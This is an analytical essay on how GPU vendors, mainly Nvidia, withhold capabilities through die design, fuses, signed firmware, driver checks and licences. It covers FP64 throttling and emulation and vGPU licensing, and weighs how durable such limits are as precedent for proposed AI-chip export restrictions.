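# Firmware and Licence Limits on GPUs as Precedent for AI Chip Restrictions

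## How GPU makers withhold capability

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers developed GPUs to draw video games, but the same parallel arithmetic also suits scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and the training of artificial intelligence. Nvidia, the dominant maker, and its smaller rival AMD sell to all of these customers. A gaming card and an engineering card can use the same die design (the die is the silicon that holds a chip's circuits), even though the engineering card costs several times as much. Often the gaming card lacks a capability only because the vendor has switched it off. This is an example of feature segmentation, which means selling versions of one chip design at different prices by withholding functions or speed from the cheaper ones.

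Since 2022, Nvidia has also used these methods to make reduced versions of its best AI chips for China, because US export rules stopped it from selling the full versions there. Researchers have proposed going further by using firmware (the low-level code that sets up a chip when it starts) to keep an AI chip from working unless its owner holds a licence. Owners of Nvidia's cards have had reasons to get past its commercial limits for many years, so the history of those limits offers some evidence of how well restrictions on AI chips would hold.

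### Faulty units and working units

Chip-making has very high fixed costs and very low costs per unit. In *The Price is Right Mysterious*, an article for Caltech's magazine, McAfee imagines a $3 billion factory that makes a $100 chip. Until the factory reaches capacity, one more chip might cost 25 cents to make. A vendor with costs like these wants to sell many products based on a few designs.

Some of those products are chips with defects. Manufacturing leaves flaws in some circuits, but a GPU repeats the same circuits so many times that the vendor can switch off a bad unit and sell the chip as a lesser model. Chipmakers call sorting chips by quality "binning" and salvaging flawed ones "harvesting". At Hot Chips 2025, a conference for chip designers, AMD explained how it makes a whole family of cards from two die designs. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD cannot disable just any unit, since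 some share transistors and others sit on data paths that their neighbours need. Nvidia planned its GTX 480 with 512 shaders, the small arithmetic units of a graphics chip, but shipped it with 480. SemiAccurate, a commentary site with a long quarrel with Nvidia, attributed the difference to binning and poor yield.

GPU developers also disable fully functional units in many cases to fit a chip to a particular card, and owners can sometimes turn them back on, according to KitGuru's *Tools may unlock disabled compute units of AMD ‘Fiji’, other GPUs*. Demand alone can also lead vendors to disable working units. TechSpot points out that if buyers want more of a cheaper model than the factory's rejected chips can supply, some of them get very capable chips under the cheaper name.

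It can be hard to tell from outside whether a disabled part works or is faulty. Intel's 486SX processor of the early 1990s had no usable maths coprocessor, unlike the more expensive 486. McAfee describes it as the regular chip with a working coprocessor disabled, sold at about two-thirds of the price. OS/2 Museum, a site on computing history, sets out a rival claim that the early ones were regular chips whose coprocessor had failed testing. If the disabled unit works, the lock is the only thing protecting the more expensive product, whereas a faulty unit adds protection because an owner who re-enables it gets a chip that makes errors.

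### Damaged goods

Economists call a deliberately reduced product a damaged good. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) observes that manufacturers may damage part of their output to charge different customers different prices, and that this can be a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. The damaged version can even cost more to make. In McAfee's best-known example, IBM sold a laser printer that printed ten pages a minute, and Hewlett-Packard released a five-page model at about half the price. IBM responded with the LaserPrinter E, the same ten-page printer with seven added chips that did nothing but slow it down.

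Selling a reduced card alongside the full one can raise a vendor's profit. In a hypothetical market, a GPU costs $100 to make, ten laboratories would each pay up to $3,000 for the full card, and forty gamers would each pay up to $600. If the vendor sells only the full card, it does best to charge $3,000 and sell only to the laboratories, for a profit of $29,000. Selling to all fifty buyers at $600 would earn $25,000. Now suppose the vendor adds a version without the functions that laboratories need, for which gamers would pay up to $500 and laboratories up to $700. The vendor can sell this version at $500 and the full card at $2,800, raising its profit to $43,000. It can't charge more for the full card because the laboratories would switch to the reduced one, which is worth $200 more to them than its price. The laboratories pay $200 less than before, and gamers also gain if the vendor prices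 the reduced card a few dollars below $500.

*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) proves that selling a reduced version does not raise profit if the reduction takes the same proportion of value from every customer. In the example, if the reduction halved the card's value to both groups, the best profit from selling two versions would be $25,000, below the $29,000 from selling the full card alone. The vendor therefore needs to restrict a feature that high-paying customers need and low-paying customers can do without. Double-precision arithmetic (FP64), which works on 64-bit numbers, is close to ideal because many scientific programs depend on it and games hardly use it. McAfee also notes that a competitive market would offer only the undamaged product when both versions cost the same to make, so the practice needs market power.

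A vendor could instead ask buyers who they are and charge accordingly, but whoever gets the low price can buy for everyone else. Building the difference into the product prevents this kind of resale, but the cheap card then contains the capability that buyers of the expensive one pay for. A laboratory that can restore that capability saves $2,300, and in the example the vendor loses the same amount. If six of the ten laboratories do this, the vendor still earns slightly more than it did with a single product. If all ten do, it earns $20,000, which is less than if it had never sold the cheap card. A commercial limit can therefore be profitable even when many buyers get around it, so a vendor's decision to keep a limit in place is weak evidence that the limit is secure.

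### Five places to put a limit

A vendor can withhold a capability at five levels, which differ mainly in what an owner would have to change to unlock it.

| Where the limit sits | How it works | What an owner would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits absent from the die | The design never included the units | The chip itself, for one with a different die |
| Fuses | One-time elements, set at the factory, cut units off or record which product the chip is | The silicon, or, if the fuse only records an identity, whatever code reads it |
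| Signed firmware | Start-up code caps a speed or leaves a function off | The firmware, and also the check that rejects altered firmware |
| Driver checks | The vendor's software on the host computer identifies the card and blocks a use | Software on a machine that the owner controls |
| Licence or contract | Terms forbid a use, or software demands a paid key | For a bare term, only the owner's conduct; for a key, the software that asks for it |

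Real products combine these methods. A fuse may permanently disconnect a block of circuits, which software cannot reverse. Another fuse may only store a model number, which the firmware or the driver (the software through which a computer's programs use the GPU) checks to determine which features to allow. The stored number is permanent, but the restriction is no stronger than the code that checks it. Knowing that a vendor "fused off" a feature is therefore not enough to tell how hard the feature is to recover.

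Contracts are the weakest method against a hobbyist because they don't physically stop anyone. But a large company with lawyers, auditors and a supplier it cannot do without may well obey a clause, even if its engineers could defeat any driver check in an afternoon.

### Signed firmware

Of the five, signed firmware has changed most in strength and matters most to the proposals for AI chips. Firmware is data, so the owner of an unprotected card can replace it. Secure boot prevents this. The manufacturer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature for each firmware file it releases. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. At start-up, the chip checks the file's signature before running it. If anyone has altered even one bit of the file, the check fails and the chip does not start.

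Old firmware still passes this check because its signature does not expire. If a vendor ships a card in March without a limit and adds the limit in June, an owner could reload the March firmware. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number on the chip. According to Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, an update can raise this number but nothing can lower it, and the chip rejects any firmware below it. Fuses are suitable for storing the number because burning one is irreversible.

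Both protections have gaps that a patient attacker can use. The ratchet moves only when a card takes the update, so a chip that its owner never updates keeps whatever weaknesses it shipped with. Petrie concludes that a single signed release with a flaw in it remains usable indefinitely on every chip last updated before that release, however carefully the vendor writes the next version. A thief who copies the signing key, or an employee who misuses it, can make any firmware look genuine. Physical attacks on the board or the die also remain possible, though Petrie expects them to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. Secure boot covers only the code that it checks, so it does not protect a limit that sits in the driver on the owner's computer.

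Nvidia's current data-centre products have these features, at least on paper. Petrie quotes the product brief for the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. The brief says that a separate device on the board authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start, with rollback protection and a way to revoke compromised keys. Public documentation gives little more detail, so outsiders mostly have to trust that the features are implemented well.

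### Why the record matters for AI chips

Governments and researchers have proposed restrictions on AI chips that use these same parts. Petrie's offline licensing, under which a chip halts when its licensed allowance of use runs out, would rely on signed firmware and the rollback ratchet. He judges it probably simpler to build than the limiter Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likens operating licences for AI chips to the product keys that unlock paid software. It also warns that commercial versions of the underlying technology are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. In Congress, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism against smuggling. The House committee's text, as quoted in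 Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), defines this mechanism as "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" or physical; on-site audits would also qualify. In November 2026 the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a co-sponsor's account that Nvidia's representatives told him the company could implement the measures, which its trade association had called potentially infeasible. That dispute is about whether a vendor can build such a mechanism, while the commercial record offers some evidence on whether one keeps working once the chip's owner wants it gone.

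### Measuring durability

Durability here means how long a limit kept the withheld capability from owners, from which owners, and on what share of units. The evidence comes from six cases: the slow double-precision arithmetic of consumer cards; Nvidia's vGPU software, which shares one GPU among several virtual machines and needs a paid licence; the 2017 contract term against using GeForce gaming cards in data centres; the Lite Hash Rate limiter on Ethereum mining; the A800 and H800, export chips with slower links between GPUs; and the chips Nvidia designed for China after the US tightened its rules in October 2023.

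Assessing each case requires knowing which of the five layers enforced the limit, who wanted to bypass it, and what resources they had. If a limit lasted ten years without a well-funded attack, that is weak evidence that it could withstand one. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The commercial cases are spread unevenly across that range and include a student with one card, a mining company with thousands, and a cloud provider that wants to avoid being caught. None of these is quite comparable to a state-backed laboratory beyond the reach of American courts.

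Describing how long a limit lasts takes two measurements, both starting when the limited product goes on sale. One ends at the first partial defeat, when owners recover some of the capability, or all of it but only on some models or under awkward conditions. The other ends at the first full defeat, when owners have all of the capability in ordinary use. The full defeat can come long after the partial one, and the press tends to report partial defeats as full ones.

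Petrie gives priority to attacks that work at low cost on thousands of chips. That seems right for AI, because training a large model takes a great many chips at once. A method that needs a skilled technician to solder each card may embarrass the vendor but unlock too few cards to matter. A modified file that anyone can download can be used on many more cards, even if it took two years to appear.

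When users bypass a limit, the vendor may patch the flaw, move the limit to a deeper layer, release a new die, drop the restriction, or do nothing because the bypass costs it less than a fix would. Only some of these responses affect cards that customers already own.

All of this evidence is biased toward bypasses found by hobbyists, who publish their successes, often within hours. A company that has recovered a capability worth millions has good reason to keep it secret. Limits may therefore have failed earlier than the recorded dates, and some that look intact may already have been bypassed.

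## Slow double-precision arithmetic on consumer cards

A double-precision number (FP64) has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. A single-precision number (FP32) has 24, or about seven decimal digits. The difference matters most when a program adds small amounts to a large total. In FP32, 16,777,216 plus 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. A simulation of the climate or of a molecule may take millions of small steps, and such errors can build up until the result is worthless. FP64 does not lose a 1 this way until the total passes nine quadrillion. Games rarely need the extra precision, since seven digits are enough to place a point on a screen, and neural networks can work with even fewer.

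These differing needs make FP64 well suited to feature segmentation. Engineers usually express a card's FP64 speed as a ratio to its FP32 speed, so a 1:8 card completes one FP64 operation in the time it needs for eight FP32 operations. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, has a ratio of 1:64. It performs 104.8 trillion FP32 operations a second (104.8 TFLOPS), which at that ratio gives 1.64 TFLOPS in FP64.

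### Ratios from 2010 to 2025

| Gaming card | Year | FP64 to FP32 | What held FP64 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 480 | 2010 | 1:8 | A cap; the same die ran at 1:2 in Tesla cards |
| GTX 680 | 2012 | 1:24 | Few FP64 units on the die |
| GTX Titan | 2013 | 1:24 or 1:3 | A switch in the driver |
| GTX 780 | 2013 | 1:24 | A cap; the same die ran at 1:3 in the Titan |
| GTX 980 Ti | 2015 | 1:32 | Few FP64 units on the die |
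| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 1:32 | Few FP64 units on the die |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 1:64 | Few FP64 units on the die |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 1:64 | Few FP64 units on the die |

*15 years of FP64 segmentation*, a February 2026 essay posted under the name fp64enjoyer, describes this decline as a deliberate way of separating consumer from enterprise cards. Feedbagel's *How the AI Boom is Changing Nvidia's 15-Year FP64 Segmentation Strategy* quotes the essay's central claim, that the 64:1 gap "is not a technology limitation". This claim is plainly right for the early cards but harder to judge for the later ones.

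FP64 throughput on gaming cards rose roughly tenfold, from 0.17 TFLOPS on the GTX 480 to 1.64 on the RTX 5090, but its ratio to FP32 fell because FP32 throughput rose 78-fold. The ratio went from 1:32 to 1:64 in 2020 because Nvidia doubled the number of FP32 units in each of the repeated blocks that make up the chip, from 64 to 128, while keeping the number of FP64 units at two. Even so, the fastest gaming card in 2025 offered only about a quarter more FP64 throughput than the GTX Titan had in 2013.

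### Throttled cards

Nvidia used the largest die of its 2010 Fermi generation in both the GTX 480, a $499 gaming card, and the Tesla C2050, a scientific computing card that cost about $2,500. The Tesla ran FP64 at half its FP32 speed, or 0.52 TFLOPS. Nvidia capped the GTX 480's FP64 speed at an eighth of its FP32 speed, or 0.17 TFLOPS. The GTX 480 had more active units and a higher clock speed, so at the Tesla's ratio it would have reached 0.67 TFLOPS, exceeding the Tesla's speed.

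With Kepler, the next generation, Nvidia sold one die at both speeds under its gaming brand. Its white paper on that die, the GK110, lists 64 FP64 units for every 192 FP32 units, a ratio of 1:3. The GTX Titan, released in February 2013 for $999, ran FP64 at 1:24 by default, but its owner could switch to the full rate in the driver's control panel. Switching also lowered the clock speed, because the extra units draw power. The card then delivered about 1.3 TFLOPS of FP64. Three months later Nvidia released the GTX 780 for $649, with the same die but no switch, so it stayed at 1:24, or about 0.17 TFLOPS.

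The Titan was in effect an official unlock at a higher price. Nvidia could sell it without undercutting the much more expensive Tesla cards, probably because the company withheld other features that large laboratories wanted, such as error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs flipped bits.

Nvidia has not published how it enforced the limit on the GTX 780. The Titan's switch shows that software could set the rate on at least one card with this die. The GTX 780's limit may have been in the driver or in a fuse, and the published specifications would be the same either way.

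There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone restoring the full FP64 rate on a throttled GeForce card. Hobbyists usually announce this kind of success, so the lack of reports is some evidence that nobody has managed it. That evidence is strongest for the three years before the Titan, when the only official way to get fast FP64 from Nvidia was to pay Tesla prices. After February 2013, a laboratory could buy a Titan for $350 more than the price of a GTX 780. This left little reason to attack the cheaper card, so the lack of reports from then on is weaker evidence that the limit was hard to break.

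### Cards without the units

By 2015 even Nvidia's largest gaming die had hardly any FP64 units to throttle. The die in the GTX 980 Ti had four for every 128 FP32 units. According to Nvidia's white paper on its 2020 gaming dies, they have two for every 128, included "to ensure any programs with FP64 code operate correctly". Nvidia put fast FP64 on separate dies for data centres, starting with the GP100 in 2016. The one later exception in its consumer range was the Titan V of 2017, which used a data-centre die, ran FP64 at half its FP32 speed and cost $2,999.

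The change came to the cheaper cards first. The GTX 680 of 2012 had a smaller die with eight FP64 units for every 192 FP32 units, a ratio of 1:24. When Nvidia capped the GTX 780 at 1:24 a year later, it limited a large die to the ratio built into the smaller one.

An RTX 5090 owner cannot unlock faster double-precision (FP64) arithmetic, because the chip lacks the hardware for it. Buying a professional card with a gaming die doesn't help either. The A40, a data-centre card, uses the same die design as the RTX 3090 and also runs FP64 at 1/64 of its single-precision rate. When FP64 was throttled, customers could get faster FP64 by buying the professional version of the same chip, but since 2015 they have needed a different chip.

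AMD kept selling throttled cards for longer than Nvidia did. Its Radeon VII, released in 2019 for $699, used the same die as its Instinct data-centre cards. The Instinct cards ran FP64 at half the single-precision rate, and AMD limited the Radeon VII to a quarter. That still gave it about 3.5 TFLOPS, more than twice the figure for Nvidia's RTX 5090, released six years later. Nvidia did not respond by raising FP64 speeds on its own gaming cards, which suggests that few of its customers chose a card for its FP64 speed. AMD soon split its designs into one architecture for data centres and another for games, and the gaming one has had slow FP64 ever since.

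### Getting FP64 results from other units

An owner cannot switch on FP64 units that the chip lacks, but can build an FP64 result out of several lower-precision operations. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) traces the idea to a 1971 method by Dekker that stores one precise number as two ordinary ones, the first holding the leading digits and the second holding the rest. Two FP32 numbers give about 48 significant bits, but they still have FP32's limited range, so a calculation with very large or very small values can fail. Each emulated operation takes perhaps ten or twenty FP32 operations, which is slow but still faster than native FP64 at 1/64 of the FP32 rate.

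A much faster method for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in scientific computing, uses tensor cores, which multiply matrices of low-precision numbers for AI. Gaming cards have many of these cores. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, can perform 660.6 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, 512 times its 1.29 trillion in FP64. The Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and three co-authors proposed in 2012, uses this extra capacity in three steps: slicing, computation and accumulation.

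Suppose a machine that can only multiply two-digit numbers has to compute 1,234 × 5,678. Slicing splits the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. The machine then multiplies each slice of the first number by each slice of the second, which gives 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Accumulation shifts each product to its proper decimal place and adds the results: 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, which is the exact answer.

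On a GPU, each slice is a matrix of 8-bit integers. The software first scales each row of one matrix and each column of the other by a power of two, so that the entries can share an exponent. It then cuts the 53 significant bits of each entry into seven or eight slices. The tensor cores multiply the slices and add the products in 32-bit integers, which are wide enough to hold the sums exactly, so rounding happens only in the final accumulation. Eight slices on each side make 64 pairs, but the software can skip those too small to affect the result, which leaves 36 matrix multiplications.

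*Ozaki Scheme II* (Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, 2025) reduced this to about 16 by using remainders instead of slices. The method scales the matrices and truncates their entries to integers. It then divides every entry by each of 16 numbers, no two of which share a factor, and keeps the remainders. The largest divisor is 256, so every remainder fits in eight bits. The tensor cores multiply the 16 pairs of remainder matrices. By the Chinese remainder theorem, only one integer in a known range has a given set of remainders, so the software can recover the full product. For example, to multiply 17 by 23 using the divisors 7, 8 and 9, it would record 17 as (3, 1, 8) and 23 as (2, 7, 5). Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives (6, 7, 4), and 391 is the only number from 0 to 503 with those remainders.

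On an RTX 4090, with matrices of 8,192 rows and columns, Ozaki and colleagues measured 0.62 TFLOPS from the native FP64 hardware and 7.4 to 9.8 TFLOPS from emulation, which was 12 to 16 times as fast. Nvidia rates the A100, its main data-centre chip of 2020, at 9.7 TFLOPS for ordinary FP64 and 19.5 on its tensor cores. A gaming card can therefore perform this one operation at a speed that recently required a data-centre chip, although Nvidia's licence terms have restricted the use of GeForce cards in data centres since 2017. The gain was much smaller on the GH200, which has fast native FP64. Emulation there reached 57 to 80 TFLOPS, compared with 61 from the native hardware.

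Slicing and accumulation normally need a few FP64 operations. Mukunoki replaced these with integer arithmetic that gives bit-for-bit identical results in ordinary cases, so the method no longer needs FP64 hardware. On an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card rated at 0.37 TFLOPS in FP64, the substitution slowed the calculation only modestly. A vendor could therefore remove every FP64 unit from a gaming die without stopping this kind of emulation. A restriction on AI chips might face the same difficulty if it limited one type of arithmetic unit but left others that could compute an equivalent result.

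### Nvidia's own support for emulation

Nvidia built the method into its own software instead of trying to block it. In slides for a supercomputing conference, Bayraktar (2025) described a plan to release FP64 emulation in the second half of that year, first as an option and later as the default. Bayraktar expected one class of solver to benefit mostly on GPUs outside the "100 class", meaning chips other than the H100 and its relatives.

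Nvidia added the feature to cuBLAS, its standard library of matrix routines. *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* explains that the library inspects each pair of matrices, works out how many bits it needs to match native accuracy, and uses the FP64 hardware instead if emulation would not be faster. Programs that already call cuBLAS can use the feature without code changes. Nvidia tested it with Quantum Espresso, a materials-science program, on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional card that uses the RTX 5090's die design. The whole program ran 1.5 times as fast with automatic settings. With precision cut to 39 bits, it ran nearly three times as fast, and its results still agreed to 12 significant digits. These are Nvidia's own benchmarks, but the gains are modest enough to be believable, since a real program spends much of its time on work other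 than multiplying matrices.

Emulation's main weakness is in that other work. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, examined eleven scientific applications and benchmarks and found that large matrix multiplications dominated only one of them. They estimate that the method suits less than a tenth of scientific computing. They work for AMD, which is preparing a chip with fast native FP64, and they chose the programs, one of which only measures memory speed. Their estimate may be low, but much scientific code does work on sparse or irregular data that does not fit the method.

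Their tests found problems even where the method does apply:

- Small matrices run slower. On Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, emulation was several times slower than native FP64 for matrices of 1,024 rows, and only clearly faster from about 4,096.
- Emulation needs a lot of memory. Two matrices of 40,960 rows and their product take 37.5 GB, and the working space brings the total to between 100 and 120 GB. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so its owner would have to split even moderately large problems into blocks.
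- Accuracy falls when a matrix mixes very large and very small values. The AMD team multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer as before. The emulated answer became less accurate even with modest scaling, and badly wrong once the powers ranged up to about 2³⁴ and beyond.

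The accuracy problem arises in the scaling step, where small entries lose digits because they share an exponent with large ones. Nvidia's library guards against this by using more bits or falling back to native FP64, but on a gaming card native FP64 runs at 1/64 the FP32 rate.

The FP64 limit has been partially, but not fully, defeated by the two measures of durability. Owners could work around it slowly with Dekker's method from the start, and the Ozaki scheme later provided a fast workaround for a minority of programs.

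### Why Nvidia held FP64 back

The simplest explanation is that Nvidia was protecting its professional cards, and it fits the throttled period very well. The GTX 480 and the GTX 780 already had the circuits, so capping them saved no silicon. The cap did save power when FP64 programs ran, as the Titan's lower clock speed shows, but Nvidia could have offered every owner the same switch instead of reserving it for the $999 Titan.

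After 2015, cost is a serious rival explanation. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so an FP64 multiplier takes nearly five times the area of an FP32 one. Designers can share some circuitry between the two formats, but gamers would still be paying for something they do not use. But saving area does not obviously require a ratio as low as 1:64, since Intel's Arc B580, a budget gaming card, runs FP64 at 1:8. Nvidia's choice both saved silicon and kept laboratories on its data-centre chips, so the design alone does not show which motive mattered more. Nvidia also left the units out of professional cards such as the A40, whose buyers would have paid for them, which suggests that cost had some influence.

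Hacker News commenter jjmarr, who reports taking yearly export-control training, offers a third explanation, that Nvidia kept FP64 performance low so that it could sell gaming cards freely around the world. Since 2006, US rules have used a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts 64-bit arithmetic because of its use in nuclear weapons research. Chips above a threshold face tighter controls on who may buy them.

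Export controls are unlikely to be the main reason for slow FP64 on consumer cards. AMD sold the Radeon VII to gamers in 2019 with about 3.5 TFLOPS of FP64, and Nvidia sold the $2,999 Titan V to the public with about 7. Both are well above the 1.64 TFLOPS of an RTX 5090. An export threshold would also limit a card's absolute speed, but Nvidia applied the same low FP64 ratios to its cheapest cards, which were far below any threshold. The rules may have discouraged a full-speed FP64 gaming card at the top of the range, but they do not explain the 1:64 ratio. The current export rules for AI chips also count lower-precision arithmetic.

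### Blackwell Ultra

For most of this period, customers who needed fast FP64 could buy Nvidia's best data-centre chip. The H100 of 2022 offered 34 TFLOPS, or 67 on its tensor cores. The B200 was the first sign of a change, offering 40 TFLOPS whether or not the tensor cores were used. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* noted that many customers moving to the B200 would pay more for less FP64, and suggested second-hand H100s for work that needed the most precision.

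Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 revision of the B200, cut FP64 throughput much further. Mukunoki compares Nvidia's figures for two otherwise similar racks of 72 GPUs. The rack with the earlier chips has 2,880 TFLOPS of FP64 and the one with Blackwell Ultra has 100, while FP32 is the same in both. For a single chip, FP64 falls from 40 TFLOPS to about 1.4, and the ratio of FP64 to FP32 is close to the 1:64 of a gaming card. The RTX 5090 has slightly more native FP64 than a data-centre chip that costs many times as much.

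Nvidia used the redesign to speed up AI work. The rack's performance in FP4, a 4-bit format used to run large models, rose by half. Nvidia also doubled the throughput of the units that handle a step of attention, the central operation of language models. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores*, a 2026 paper on emulation, attributes the industry-wide shift to the spread of those models, for which vendors now reserve much of their limited silicon.

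Emulation makes up for part of the loss. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 1.1 TFLOPS of native FP64 on a Blackwell Ultra chip and between 74 and 88 TFLOPS with emulation on its 8-bit floating-point units, using very large matrices. Emulation on the 8-bit integer units reached only about 12 TFLOPS, because Nvidia had cut those units as well. Nvidia's own flagship therefore needed emulation software, which also helps to explain why the company was willing to support it on cards with gaming dies.

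Market segmentation cannot explain Blackwell Ultra, because Nvidia took FP64 away from the customers who paid the most. AI companies had become far more valuable to Nvidia than laboratories, and they had no use for FP64. Nvidia's next data-centre chip, Rubin, restores some of the lost performance. Gülen (2026), citing a report in The Register, gives Rubin 33 TFLOPS of native FP64, one less than the H100, and up to 200 TFLOPS for emulated FP64 matrix multiplication. AMD has separate chips for AI and science, the MI455X and the MI430X, and the MI455X has 5 TFLOPS of FP64. A laboratory that wants native FP64 now has to check each data-centre chip for it, whereas a few years ago it could buy the most expensive one.

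## Virtual GPUs: a driver lock and a paid licence

For many years, Nvidia withheld GPU sharing from its gaming cards through software alone. The cards already had the necessary circuits, whereas recent gaming cards lack those needed for fast FP64.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. One server can run dozens of them under a program called a hypervisor, which divides the server's processor and memory among them. A GPU is harder to divide. The hypervisor can give the whole card to one virtual machine, which is called passthrough, but then the others can't use it. Nvidia's vGPU software instead gives each virtual machine a fixed share of the card's memory and lets the machines take turns on its processing units. An engineering firm could put a 48 GB card in a server and give eight designers 6 GB each. The designers would work on ordinary laptops while the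 server ran their software and sent the picture to their screens.

Nvidia markets vGPU to organisations that run business software, heavy graphics or AI development from a data centre. These customers buy a card that Nvidia has approved for vGPU, then pay for licences, which Nvidia sells separately for streamed applications, office desktops and professional workstations. List prices have been roughly $50 a year for an office desktop and $250 a year for a workstation, so licences for the eight designers would cost their firm about $2,000 a year on top of the card.

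Nvidia uses separate driver locks to make users buy an approved card and a licence. Its host driver, which runs alongside the hypervisor and creates the virtual GPUs, accepts only approved cards, most of them data-centre and professional models. A guest driver inside each virtual machine slows the GPU down unless the driver obtains a licence. To avoid paying for licences, someone who owns an approved card has to defeat only the guest driver's lock, while a GeForce owner has to defeat both.

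### How a virtual machine gets its licence

A customer needs an Nvidia Enterprise Account to download the software or get technical support, according to Nvidia's *GRID Software Quick Start Guide*. A licence server assigns licences from the customer's pool to the virtual machines that need them. Nvidia runs such a server in its cloud, but a customer can also run one on its own network, which suits sites that keep their machines off the internet.

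According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine's driver requests a licence over the network when the machine starts. The machine keeps the licence until it shuts down and then returns it to the pool. If the server doesn't answer, the driver keeps trying. In one of the guide's sample logs, it tries again every 12 to 18 seconds until it succeeds.

A licence lasts one day by default, and the driver has to obtain a new one before it expires. An administrator can choose any period from ten minutes to seven days. Under the default setting, a running machine can therefore lose contact with the server for up to a day before its licence expires.

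The server identifies machines by their MAC addresses, the numbers that identify network connections. The hypervisor assigns a virtual machine's MAC address, so the licence isn't tied to a particular GPU, which is useful to a company that moves virtual machines between servers. But a machine that crashes doesn't return its licence, which can cause trouble for paying customers. Nvidia (2025) warns that test systems, where virtual machines start and stop all day, can run out of licences because they can stay checked out for seven days after a crash.

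The basic design dates back at least to when Nvidia sold the product as GRID. An early *GRID Licensing User Guide* describes the same process of borrowing a licence at start-up and returning it at shutdown. Nvidia had published an edition of that guide by November 2016.

### What an unlicensed machine loses

Every virtual machine starts at full speed. If it has no licence, the driver then reduces its performance in two steps.

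| Time since start-up | Graphics | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames a second | Programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, run more slowly |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames a second, and some programs fail to start or display correctly | CUDA stops working |

A machine returns to full performance whenever it obtains a licence, although some programs may need a restart. The delay protects customers from faults in the licensing system. If the licence server fails at nine in the morning, staff whose machines are just starting can work normally for 20 minutes and slowly for the rest of the day.

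It also gives a user without a licence 20 minutes of full performance each time the machine starts. That is enough to try the product or demonstrate it, but of little use for a computation that runs for days.

Nvidia has since made the terms for AI and other computing work both stricter and more lenient. According to *Licensing*, its current documentation for those products, an unlicensed machine still gets 20 minutes, but its computing performance then drops straight to an idle level. A machine that had a licence and lost contact with the server gets seven days at full capability by default. This allowance keeps customers from losing a week's computation to a network fault, but it also lets a customer who disconnects on purpose continue for a week. Petrie's offline licensing for AI chips would involve a similar trade-off, because a larger licensed allowance reduces the harm from a missed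 renewal but lets an owner who has lost permission keep computing for longer.

### Licences that only a contract enforces

For some uses, Nvidia has no software check. A company needs a licence to run ordinary office programs with passthrough or on a server without virtualisation, but Nvidia enforces this requirement only through the end-user agreement. In these cases the driver never contacts a licence server, and Nvidia's status command shows the product as licensed whether or not anyone has paid.

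Application streaming combines the two methods. Suppose 30 employees share one virtual machine that runs their accounting program. The agreement requires 30 licences, one for each simultaneous user, but the software checks for only one, so the company could buy a single licence without any slowdown. In a later edition of the guide, Nvidia removed one VMware product from the list of contract-only uses and left the arrangement otherwise unchanged.

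Nvidia could presumably count those users, since other vendors' software does. Its choice not to suggests that it expects enough business customers to pay without a technical check. Some may not pay, but a stricter check would create its own problems, such as support calls when it fails on an honest customer.

### Turning a GeForce into a Quadro

The host driver's lock uses the card's product identity, which Nvidia's customers had learned to change two decades earlier. Quadro was Nvidia's brand of cards for designers and engineers, often with the same chip as a GeForce. Nvidia's driver read an identification number from the card and turned on professional features if the number belonged to a Quadro.

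On some early cards, small components on the circuit board set part of this number. Around 2000, hobbyists found that altering those components could make the driver treat a GeForce as a Quadro. This required soldering and could ruin the card. Within a couple of years, anyone with a suitable card could get much the same result in minutes, without touching the hardware, by using RivaTuner, a free program for adjusting graphics cards.

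Nvidia changed its drivers to resist the program, and RivaTuner's author found a way round the changes. On later chips Nvidia protected the number, which ended most software conversions. Conversions made by altering the board remained possible for longer. In 2013 a member of an electronics forum altered a GTX 690, then one of Nvidia's most expensive gaming cards, so that the driver treated it as a professional model.

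A converted card didn't always match a real Quadro, which could have more memory, error correction or a different chip configuration. Changing the card's number recovered only the features that the driver had withheld because of the old number. Professional buyers also had other reasons to choose a Quadro, such as technical support from Nvidia and design software that its makers had tested on the card.

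### vgpu_unlock

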